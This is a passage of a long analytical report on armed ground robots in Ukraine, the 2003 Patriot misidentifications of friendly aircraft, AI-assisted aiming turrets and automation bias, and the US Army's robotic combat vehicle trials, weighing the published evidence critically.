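By the unit's own account, a person decided when to shoot, but OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, credits an "AI system" with engaging the enemy directly. The robot may have had some navigation software, as the entry states.

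The published accounts disagree about how much of the 45 days the robot spent on guard. In Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove out each day and withdrew to a covered location each evening. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians for 45 straight days*, it served at several positions when a local command post asked for it, and left every two days for servicing about 4 kilometres behind the line. Each service took four hours at first. Charter97 (2026) reports that extra batteries cut this to two. If servicing was the only interruption, the robot was available for most of each 48-hour cycle:

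(48 h − 4 h) ÷ 48 h ≈ 92 percent

(48 h − 2 h) ÷ 48 h ≈ 96 percent

If it also withdrew for, say, twelve hours every night, it guarded the crossroads less than half the time. Both accounts can be true if the covered location was close enough for a quick return. But Zinkevych told Business Insider that only the robot was at the position, so the position was empty while it was away. "Held" would then mean that the Russians did not get past, which is useful but less than continuous occupation.

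The date is uncertain too. Washington Technology places the mission in the summer of 2025, but Business Insider (2025) reports that the brigade launched NC13 in September, and according to Nasha Niva the commander said the robot had fought in fog, rain and snow. The claim was public by November, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, so the mission most likely took place in the autumn. The spokesperson described continuous aerial surveillance, but bad weather may have interrupted it. Zinkevych said the robot was especially valuable when visibility was too poor for aerial drones, because Russian groups tried to break through then.

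All of these accounts come from the brigade, its corps or the robot's maker. Zinkevych gave the first in an interview with DevDroid, which sells the robot, and called it one of the best on the market. Business Insider could not verify where or when the corps had filmed its footage. No account includes the number of Russian attempts to get through.

Zinkevych also says in Nasha Niva that the Russians never hit the robot and never realised they were fighting a machine. His evidence is that Ukraine intercepted no radio messages about it. This is weak evidence, because the Russians might have discussed the robot on a channel Ukraine did not hear. If he is right, surprise helped the robot survive, and a later robot at a similar crossroads may not have that advantage.

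A smaller model from the same maker survived an artillery strike in March 2026 and then fired on Russian infantry, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault* (2026). This time the robot was helping soldiers who held the position themselves. DevDroid also supplied this account.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

On 6 November 2026, Ukrainian media picked up Russian reports of a much larger attack, in which the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, sent 28 ground robots and no infantry against Russian positions near Lyman. In *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots"), written for the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, Matusiak (2026) identifies the defenders as units of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near the Chornyi Zherebets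 river.

Defense Express, again citing Russian channels, reports that two robots had automatic grenade launchers, eighteen had two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. An AT4 fires a single shot, so those eighteen robots had 36 shots between them and were then unarmed, and each explosive robot could attack only once. That left two robots capable of sustained fire, which would have been very few to hold a captured position against a counterattack.

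According to the Russian channels, reconnaissance found the group, and FPV and bomb-dropping drones then beat it back. In *Тривожний дзвіночок* ("Alarm bell"), also for 24 Kanal, Kolesnikova (2026) reports that Russian war correspondents still found the attack worrying.

None of these accounts gives the number of robots lost, the cause of each loss or the distance the robots covered. Russian drones may have destroyed all 28, or only the leading robots before operators turned the rest back. Some robots could also have bogged down or lost their control links before any drone attacked them.

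Even the figure of 28 is a Russian claim, and Russian sources had a reason to exaggerate it, since defeating a larger attack would be a larger victory. There is stronger evidence that the battle took place. Igal Levin, an Israeli military commentator, drew attention to footage of it, and Russian channels called it the largest battle involving ground robots ever recorded on video.

The robots' degree of autonomy is unclear. Matusiak says remote control kept Ukrainian soldiers out of danger. He also connects the attack with a tactic called Griffon, in which heavy aerial drones drop ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and the robots then advance autonomously, but he does not say that any of the 28 arrived this way. If some did, they had a much shorter drive than robots starting from the Ukrainian side. The Russian explanation for the defeat is that drones hit the robots,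 which would have happened whether the robots were remotely controlled or autonomous.

### Why guarding is easier than attacking

The robot's successful defense of the crossroads and the failed attack near Lyman differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the difference in outcome is unsurprising because guarding a position avoids several things that teleoperated robots do badly.

A gun at a crossroads covers the same ground every day. The operator can work out the distance to each landmark in advance, and learns the normal view well enough to be more likely to notice when something has moved. In an attack, the view changes every few metres, and the operator has to find hidden defenders while watching for craters. Aiming is also easier from a parked vehicle, and SWORDS and the Uran-9 could not fire their main weapons on the move.

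The guard robot also drove little, about 8 kilometres every two days for servicing, presumably over ground its crew knew well. An attacking robot has to cross ground that the enemy has had time to mine and watch. RAND notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade across obstacles that stop wheels and tracks. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that a ground robot mission is "significantly more difficult" to plan and carry out than an aerial one because there are many more obstacles.

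The control link is also easier to maintain when a robot guards a position than when it attacks. A crew can choose a firing position where the signal is good, test it, and put a relay nearby, whereas an attacking robot drives away from its relays and closer to the enemy's jammers. If the link drops, an attacking robot stops where the defenders can see it. A guard robot is still behind cover, and its operator may regain control before any Russians appear, although a failure during a Russian attack would leave the road open.

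Armed robots need servicing because they soon run out of power and ammunition. The corps told Washington Technology that there is "never enough" of either. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the Russians find and destroy them. The crossroads robot could make regular trips to a crew 4 kilometres back. But a robot that has just reached a Russian trench is low on power and ammunition, and supplies have to reach it along the route it fought through.

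Attacking a position is harder for robots than guarding one, because they have to find every defender rather than just keep the enemy away. A soldier in a cellar can wait until the robots' batteries run down. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) argues that Ukraine still needs infantry to clear and hold built-up areas when small Russian groups get into them.

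Robots are best suited to attacks in which the target cannot move and the robot need not return. In late February 2026, Russian troops held a thick-walled school in Kupiansk and had hung nets over the windows to stop aerial drones. The Khartiia Corps sent ground robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired thermobaric rockets, which are especially destructive in enclosed spaces, and drove the Russians from the windows. The Ukrainian commander told Deccan Herald that two others then exploded in or beside the building, which collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. The robots only had to destroy the school, so they did not have to search and hold it, which is the hardest part of an infantry assault.

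Ukraine has also used armed robots to counterattack behind its own lines. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones killed five Russian infiltrators hiding in buildings north of Dobropillya. The robots did not have to cross the front line, and Russia had not managed to block their operators' Starlink links.

NC13 seems well aware of how hard it is to combine driving and shooting. Defence Leaders describes a trial for manufacturers in which operators in a bunker with restricted visibility drove robots along a 6-to-7-kilometre route and then had to shoot accurately after crossing rough ground. Zinkevych said the aim was to put the makers "into our conditions", not to pass or fail them. The trial was much closer to an operational test than a factory demonstration is, but the route was only about a third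 as long as one NC13 had to cover in a real attack. ArmyInform's *Total sweep* (2026) reports that the company drove explosives 20 kilometres to a Russian group, despite attempts to stop the vehicle with FPV drones, and that Ukrainian infantry then occupied the area.

### The people and aerial drones behind each action

All three Ukrainian successes involved aerial drones and soldiers as well as ground robots. The publicly available figures are incomplete, especially for the people involved.

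| Action | Ground robots | Aerial drones | People known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hlyboke, December 2024 | Number unpublished | About 50 | Planners, operators, and soldiers who entered and held the position |
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | Several | At least one | Operators, and infantry who received the prisoners |
| Crossroads, 2025 | One | Number unpublished | At least one operator, drone crews, a command post and a service crew |
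| Near Lyman, 2026 | 28, by Russian accounts | Number unpublished | Operators, number unpublished |

If the robot was on duty around the clock during its 45 days at the crossroads and each operator worked an eight-hour shift, the company needed at least three operators. It also needed people to fly the aerial drones and service the robot. Zinkevych says in Nasha Niva that the robot replaced three to six soldiers, so it may well have required as many people as it replaced.

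That comparison slightly favors the infantry, because an infantry post also depends on drone pilots, commanders and people who bring food. Three to six soldiers could not have stayed at a crossroads under fire for 45 days without relief either. As with supply runs, the clearest gain was that nobody had to be at the most dangerous spot.

The 28 robots near Lyman would have needed 28 drivers if each driver controlled one. Khartiia's operators sometimes handled several machines each, so the corps may have used fewer drivers, but some robots would then have been left unattended while their operators dealt with others.

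Operators also take time to replace, as people from civilian fields may need up to six weeks of training, according to Defence Leaders. Zinkevych calls it unacceptable to risk a life by sending someone to retrieve a robot, and his unit uses other robots for recovery when it can. At Hlyboke, however, soldiers had to enter the position, though the robots had made that much safer.

### How strong the case for armed robots is

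The best evidence that these robots are useful comes from the trench in the Kharkiv region. Infantry had lost soldiers attacking it. When robots attacked the same trench, two Russians surrendered without any Ukrainian being exposed to their fire. Few battles allow such a direct comparison, although the earlier assaults may have weakened the defenders or used up their ammunition.

Robots also have a psychological effect that aerial drones may lack. Obi, a special operations soldier, told CEPA that a robot with a machine gun is often more intimidating than an infantryman, because soldiers understand how to fight another human. The surrender in July 2025 fits his view. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports another, in which three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026.

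Nor do armed robots need a high success rate to be worth sending. At the prices of $10,000 to $30,000 that Washington Technology gives for a ground robot, the 28 vehicles used near Lyman would have cost:

28 × $10,000 = $280,000

28 × $30,000 = $840,000

Weapons would add to this, but an army short of soldiers might reasonably accept losing every vehicle if an infantry assault on the same position would have killed several people. Commanders behave as if armed robots work. The corps' commander, Andriy Biletskyi, thinks that using more ground robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent in 2026, according to CEPA.

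This is a good argument for continuing to use the robots, but without a count of attempts it leaves open how often they succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot guarding a crossroads has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed on any given day. Its chance of lasting 45 days is:

0.95^45 ≈ 10 percent

If ten units each tried this once, the chance that at least one robot would last the full period is:

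1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 65 percent

The public would then probably hear about the one robot that succeeded and not the nine that failed. There is no evidence that nine others failed, but the same story could have come from a method that works nine times in ten or once in ten.

The evidence also comes from a small part of the army. The Third Army Corps or its 3rd Assault Brigade carried out three of the four actions. Zinkevych commanded at least two of them and is the main source for both. A corps officer claimed in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that half of all Ukrainian ground robots fight with this corps. The corps reported more than 18,000 robot missions in its first year and gave totals for wounded evacuated and cargo moved, but not for failures. Results from such a well-equipped and experienced formation probably overstate what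 an ordinary brigade could do.

National figures do not help much in counting missions by armed robots. Deccan Herald reports that robots with explosives, guns or other weapons carried out more than 9,000 missions in one month of early 2026. That figure is almost certainly the total for all ground robots, since the official count of missions of every kind was not much lower in January.

A successful attack can also involve heavy losses of robots. Paul Clayton, an executive at the robot maker Milrem Robotics, told Breaking Defense that on a visit to Ukraine he had heard of attacks that used ten or more ground robots against one objective, sending in another whenever the Russians destroyed one. That may be a sensible way to use cheap machines, but footage of the last robot arriving would not show those destroyed before it.

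Claims that an attack was the first of its kind add little to the evidence. Matusiak's headline calls the attack near Lyman the first in history to use only robots, but Khartiia had made a similar claim almost two years earlier, and the article itself mentions a three-robot assault in May 2026. A Russian propagandist even called Russia's failed 2024 assault with grenade-launcher robots a success, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Kamikaze Drones Targeted New Russian Combat Robots Equipped With Grenade Launchers* (2024), which reports that five or six robots took part near Berdychi, close to Avdiivka.

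Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, accepts that the robots reduce casualties but thinks they cannot yet replace people on a large scale, the Atlantic Council reports. Dmytro, a soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade, told CEPA: "Where there is no Ukrainian infantry, the enemies will be."

### What a full after-action record would contain

A useful record of a robot attack would start with the objective, the number and condition of the defenders, and any earlier attempts on the same position. It would list every robot the unit sent, with its weapon, which functions software controlled, how far it travelled and what stopped it. For the attack near Lyman, the list would have 28 entries. It would separate the robots that Russian drones destroyed from those that got stuck, lost their link or turned back, because each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

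The record would also need to list which machine hit what. About 50 drones were overhead at Hlyboke, so the ground robots may have done only a small part of the damage, and only such a list could settle this. A count of the operators, drone pilots, mechanics and follow-up soldiers would show whether the unit needed fewer people or only moved them further back. The record should also include any injuries during the recovery of robots, even if they happened the next day.

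For a defensive mission, the most important entries are the hours the robot spent in position, the number of times the enemy tried to pass, and every interruption of the link. These would show whether the crossroads was empty at night and whether "constant attack" meant daily assaults or an occasional patrol. For an attack, a later entry should also state who held the ground after a day and a week.

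Records of individual missions would still mislead if the army kept only those of successful ones, so it would have to log failed and cancelled missions in the same form. Ukraine has reason not to publish all this during the war, because routes and details of radio links would help Russia. But the numbers of robots sent, lost and returned reveal much less, and the army could release them after a delay, as it did with its account of the July 2025 attack. Much of the raw material should already exist, since operators need a robot's video to drive it.

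## Mistaken targets: the Patriot in 2003 and AI-assisted aiming on ground robots

Operators chose the targets in Ukraine's best-documented robot attacks, so those attacks reveal little about what happens when software misidentifies a target. The best public investigation of such an error by a ground-based weapon concerns the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. A crew operates each Patriot battery from a control station connected to a radar and up to eight launchers, so it is not a robot vehicle, but its software classifies what the radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software twice reported an incoming missile where there was only a friendly aircraft. Patriot missiles shot down both aircraft, killing three people.

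*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are easier to make. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

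### How a Tornado became a missile on the screen

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a British board of inquiry found.

The first error was that the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, and the pilot's descent towards the base from nearly 18,000 feet matched its criteria. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat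 from Iraq.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have corrected the mistake. The battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery got no answer in Mode 4, and nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's equipment had passed a Mode 4 check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

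The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was acting alone. With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

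That left the crew about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, but had little information beyond the software's classification.

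### The order that launched a missile

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, believing it was Iraqi. The attack caused no casualties.

Commanders had meanwhile adopted the workaround of leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft.

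An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the missile neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

This case involved much more autonomy than the Tornado case. The software classified a target and fired at it, and the only human input was an order whose effect the officer had not foreseen. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence against the track was easier to see afterwards, and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

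### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and intercepted at least eight. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.

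An error rate like that does not require bad software. The board's task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, and pointed out that the possible encounters between them ran into the millions. If every flight had passed every unit once, and the software had mistaken only one friendly aircraft in a million for a missile, the result would have been:

41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million encounters

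2.5 million ÷ 1 million ≈ 2.5 false missiles

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 9) ≈ 22 percent of all missile warnings

Most aircraft never came near most batteries, so the real number of encounters was smaller and the error rate presumably higher. Counting only the two shootdowns also leaves out any false warnings on which crews did not fire. According to CBS-11 News (2004), Robert Riggs, a reporter who had been embedded with a battery, found evidence that Patriot radars had shown friendly aircraft as incoming threats.

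The crews' trust in the software would have made sense in the war the designers planned for, with many missiles arriving at once and few friendly aircraft in the air. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so a missile warning was much less likely to be correct, even though the software was just as accurate.

### What the tests had found and what they had left out

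Testers had known for years that the Patriot targeted friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that soldiers using simulated missiles on the test range would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been real. The military confirmed similar problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In March 2000, the system targeted friendly aircraft twice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Operational testers had also seen the Patriot mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that later killed the Tornado's crew. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *Machine Failing*, writes that the Army neither corrected this problem nor included it in operator training.

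The tests had not covered interference between batteries. In *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, DOT&E reports that only one simulator was available for the initial operational test of the newest version, the PAC-3. The Army could therefore test only one battery at a time. That test could not reveal ghost tracks that arise between neighbouring radars, or how a battalion officer's order would affect several batteries at once. Pre-war tests probably did not cover the standby workaround either, because commanders introduced it after the Tornado was lost.

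| Link in the chain | Known before the war? | Remedy that investigators favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft classified as missiles | Yes, from tests and exercises | Criteria based on the weapons the enemy actually has |
| No reply to IFF signals | Yes, from many exercises | Repair Mode 4, check each aircraft after take-off, and warn the cockpit of every type of failure |
| Battery without a wider picture | DOT&E's account does not mention it | Better data-sharing between air-defence systems, and closer liaison |
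| Interference between batteries | Not covered by one-battery tests | Simulators for whole battalions, and exercises with many aircraft types |
| Crews trained to trust the software | Hawley had warned of it in 1992 | More operator control, with new software, displays and training |

The British board could do little about the American software. Its published recommendations mainly concern the Tornado's IFF and airspace planning, and it asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Tornado's crew had followed the published procedures, but the people who wrote them had not considered where the Patriots were.

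The Army's reasons for leaving known faults in place are less clear. The task force said it "remains puzzled" that the IFF problem had never led to a robust fix. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Army bought software, because soldiers could comment only when the design was nearly finished and expensive to change. Hawley agrees, but also blames complacency after 1991. Complacency better explains why training left out a known error, since the Army could have warned crews about it without changing any software.

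### Whether more human control would have helped

The task force's call for more operator control is open to dispute. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the classification. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening at the right moment.

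The Tornado case partly supports both sides. The crew decided to fire, so requiring human approval was not a sufficient safeguard. But according to the British board, a wider view of the airspace or a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. An operator is therefore most useful when they have information the software lacks or enough time for the track to become clearer. However, a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed.

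After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and encouraged crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

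### What AI-assisted aiming does on a ground robot

Software has a smaller role in the turrets that Ukraine put on ground robots in 2025 and 2026. One of them, the Wolly, carries a 7.62 mm machine gun and comes from DevDroid, which also made the robot that guarded the crossroads. According to *The Wolly*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the software detects people and equipment in the camera image, locks on to a target, tracks it and calculates where to point the gun. A bullet takes well over a second to travel 900 metres and falls on the way, so the gun has to point above a distant target, and also ahead of it if the target is walking.

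The ministry also says the Wolly is capable of up to 130 hours of "autonomous operation", which almost certainly refers to battery life rather than autonomous target selection.

In Litnarovych's *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*, DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, says one detection mode alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves and another specifically detects people. He says the daytime camera can detect a person at up to 1,000 metres and the thermal camera at roughly 600 to 700, depending on the weather. The company trained the software on combat footage from the front.

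Detecting a person is much easier than identifying an enemy. The ministry writes of "enemy personnel", but Poritskyi mentions only people, and neither explains how the software would tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. The operator therefore still has to tell friend from foe, a problem Anisimov raised after Syria, and to recognise civilians, the wounded and soldiers who are trying to surrender.

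Poritskyi told Espreso that a soldier in a bunker controls the Wolly with a tablet and fires its gun remotely. If the soldier also chooses each target, the Wolly is a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

This operator is better placed than the Patriot crew, who saw only a symbol. The turret provides video, so an operator who sees a white flag or a familiar armband can hold fire. This check weakens with distance. On a thermal camera at 600 metres, a person may be little more than a bright smudge, and the operator's main reason for believing it is a soldier may be the box the software has drawn around it. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that a system's interface can contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

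### The landing on the Kinburn Spit

On 13 July 2026, Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced that a crewless boat had landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of sand on the Black Sea coast that Russia had occupied in 2022. No soldiers landed with the robot, unlike in the Ukrainian commando raid on the spit two years earlier.

The brigade's video shows the boat running onto the beach and lowering a ramp. A wheeled robot then drives ashore and fires its machine gun at something beyond the beach (Newdick, 2026, *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat*). UNITED24 Media, cited in eWeek's *Ukraine Deploys Machine Gun Robot From Sea Drone on Russian-Held Shore* (2026), reported that the turret was a Wolly. Newdick thinks the vehicle belonged to the Rys family, while Noone calls it an ARK-1.

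It is unclear whether any Russians were on the spit when the robot landed. Newdick reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think-tank, had described a Russian withdrawal from the spit in June, and that Ukraine's southern command said on 25 June that the evacuation was continuing. Trench Art's *Ukraine Just Organized The First All-Robot D-Day* (2026) dates the landing to that day and reports that the robot fired on a Russian installation. If that date is right, the robot may have met the last of the retreating troops, but if the landing took place in July, it may have fired at an empty position. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground. Naval drone was landing craft* (2026) calls the shore Russian-held but says neither side fully controls the spit.

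The brigade has not disclosed the objective or what happened after the robot opened fire. Trench Art considers the landing more an experiment than a serious operation, and Newdick suggests it was reconnaissance, a demonstration or both. The video is good evidence that a boat can deliver an armed robot to a beach.

The landing provides almost no evidence about AI-assisted aiming. The published accounts do not report whether the detection software was switched on, whether it found the target or whether the gun hit anything. The landing would also have been an easy test of telling friend from foe, because there were no Ukrainian soldiers ashore whom the software or the operator could have mistaken for Russians.

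### The 1 percent estimate and the decision to fire

Ark Robotics' chief executive, who uses the pseudonym Achi, estimates that at most 1 percent of systems in combat are truly autonomous. In Business Insider's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped* (2025), he said that armed forces want complete reliability "and the AI is just not there".

Achi gave no count to support the figure, and he was apparently referring to aerial drones as well as ground robots. But Business Insider also reports that his company makes autonomous robots for more than 20 Ukrainian brigades, so he had more reason to exaggerate autonomy than to play it down. Production figures in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* point to a similar scale. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI features:

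10,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5 percent

Many of those 10,000 would not have counted as truly autonomous. The autonomous share has probably grown since 2024, but Bidochko wrote in September 2026 that operators keep the power to make important decisions.

Ukrainian officials have a moral reason for keeping a person in the decision to fire. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) recounts that one official told Defense One that Ukrainian forces operate among civilians, including children and elderly people, and that letting robots decide to kill there would be "a very dangerous development". Tsvok told AP that Ukraine's plans for battlefield AI aimed for faster decisions and better coordination, not fully autonomous "killer robots".

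Technical limits are another reason to keep a human approving each shot. CSIS lists sensors that malfunction in bad weather and software that performs poorly against fast-moving or camouflaged targets. If the technology improves, only the moral reason will remain, and it will be harder to uphold when links fail, because an operator who has lost the picture cannot approve a shot. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the British think-tank RUSI, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to be working hard on full autonomy to get around jamming. CSIS also expects operators to shift towards higher-level supervision, which is close to what Patriot crews did in 2003.

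### What the missing error rates leave open

DevDroid and the ministry publish detection ranges, and the ministry adds that the Wolly has hit people more than 900 metres away. Janes (2025) reports that the Estonian company Milrem Robotics tested another Ukrainian turret, the Buria, on its own robot and announced precise engagements at up to 1,100 metres. None of these accounts gives a rate of false alarms or missed targets, or describes an independent trial or a mistaken engagement. Armies and manufacturers may have such figures, and independent trials may exist elsewhere. But the published ranges cannot show whether the turrets classify people reliably, or how they compare with a soldier watching the same screen.

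Ukraine does measure errors in other military software. CSIS describes a defence ministry team that tests its models for analysing drone footage on new images, including camouflaged tanks, partly to measure false positives. CSIS also gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a microphone network for detecting drones and cruise missiles. This could mean that 1.6 percent of Zvook's alarms are false, so an operator can nearly always believe them, or that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, in which case passing cars and birds could produce far more alarms than missiles do.

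The same question matters for a turret that guards a road. Imagine that it gives one false alarm an hour during the 130 hours that its battery lasts, and that Russians approach four times:

4 ÷ (4 + 130) ≈ 3 percent of alarms are real

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much, but an operator who had checked dozens of false alarms from swaying branches might well come to trust the turret too little and miss the fourth group of Russians. If false alarms were rare, an operator might instead trust the turret too much and stop checking the box on the screen after it had been right a hundred times.

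The lack of reported mistakes is not very reassuring either. Even 100 engagements without an error would be weak evidence, since a turret that chose wrongly 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of such a record:

0.97^100 ≈ 5 percent

Mistakes by a turret would also be harder to discover. The Tornado left wreckage and a data recorder, and two governments wanted to know why its crew had died. When a machine gun kills someone 900 metres away, on ground that neither side can safely enter, the video may be the only evidence of who it was. The unit that fired decides whether to publish that video.

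## US Army trials of robotic combat vehicles

The US Army spent about five years on trials of the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), an armed robot meant to scout ahead of crewed armour and guard its flanks. It halted the programme in May 2025, before any RCV had been used in combat. The Patriot's testers had found faults that the Army left in place. In the RCV trials, soldiers gave their opinions year after year, but the public learned very little about how well the robots performed.

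In the early trials, soldiers in crewed vehicles controlled the robotic ones remotely, with some software to help them find targets, so the trials mostly tested teleoperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army hoped that better navigation and AI would eventually let one operator control several robots. That required vehicles that could drive themselves off-road, which an official involved in the programme said in 2024 were still a long way off.

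### Three sizes of robot, then one

The Army had tried to build self-driving combat vehicles before. Its Future Combat Systems programme, which started in 2003, included an Autonomous Navigation System for a family of vehicles. A 2012 timeline from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, shows the Army deferring or cancelling those vehicles one after another. The Army cancelled the last of them, along with the navigation system, in 2011.

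The January 2019 RCV plan had three variants. The Light, at up to 10 tons, was expendable, meaning the Army accepted that it would lose some in combat. The Medium, at 10 to 20 tons, was supposed to last longer, and the Heavy, at 20 to 30 tons, was supposed to survive as well as a crewed vehicle. In January 2020 the Army chose QinetiQ to build four Lights and Textron to build four Mediums. It postponed the Medium in 2023, and by March 2024 it had replaced all three variants with one vehicle on a common chassis, which meant that much of the soldiers' feedback was about vehicles the Army no longer planned to buy.

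### What the soldiers' experiments measured

The first large experiment took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division spent five weeks manoeuvring with two control vehicles and four robots. The robots were old M113 armoured carriers used as stand-ins, with cameras all round and 7.62 mm machine guns.

The clearest published measurement is the control link's range. MilitarySpot, reprinting an Army article, reports that soldiers could control the robots at up to 2,000 metres but struggled to reach that distance in dense forest. In Military Times' *Army's 4th ID runs robot wingmen on scouting maneuvers* (2020), Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, spoke of extending the battlefield by 2 km. The link could barely reach that far in the open, which left no margin for trees or enemy jamming.

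Other results were qualitative. Coffman praised a map that showed soldiers where their robots were. But the target-recognition software worked only when the vehicle stood still, according to Janes, and the weapon needed better stabilisation, as did those on SWORDS and the Uran-9. Operators also had trouble judging depth on their screens, as Rivero had with his Talon in Afghanistan.

Coffman told reporters that the experiment was "100% successful because we learned". Learning is a fair standard for an early experiment, which is meant to find out what the technology can do. But any result would meet that standard, so meeting it doesn't show whether the robot was good enough to use in combat.

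The Army probably has better data. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* reported that a third party would evaluate the crews and vehicles, and that senior leaders would hear the findings. Such an evaluation would normally cover speed, breakdowns and how often a person had to step in. Defense Daily's *Army Details Lessons Learned To Date On Robotic Combat Vehicle Effort* reports that officials wanted new ways to reduce the mental burden on operators. This suggests that the burden was too heavy, but it doesn't show how much of a soldier's attention a robot took up.

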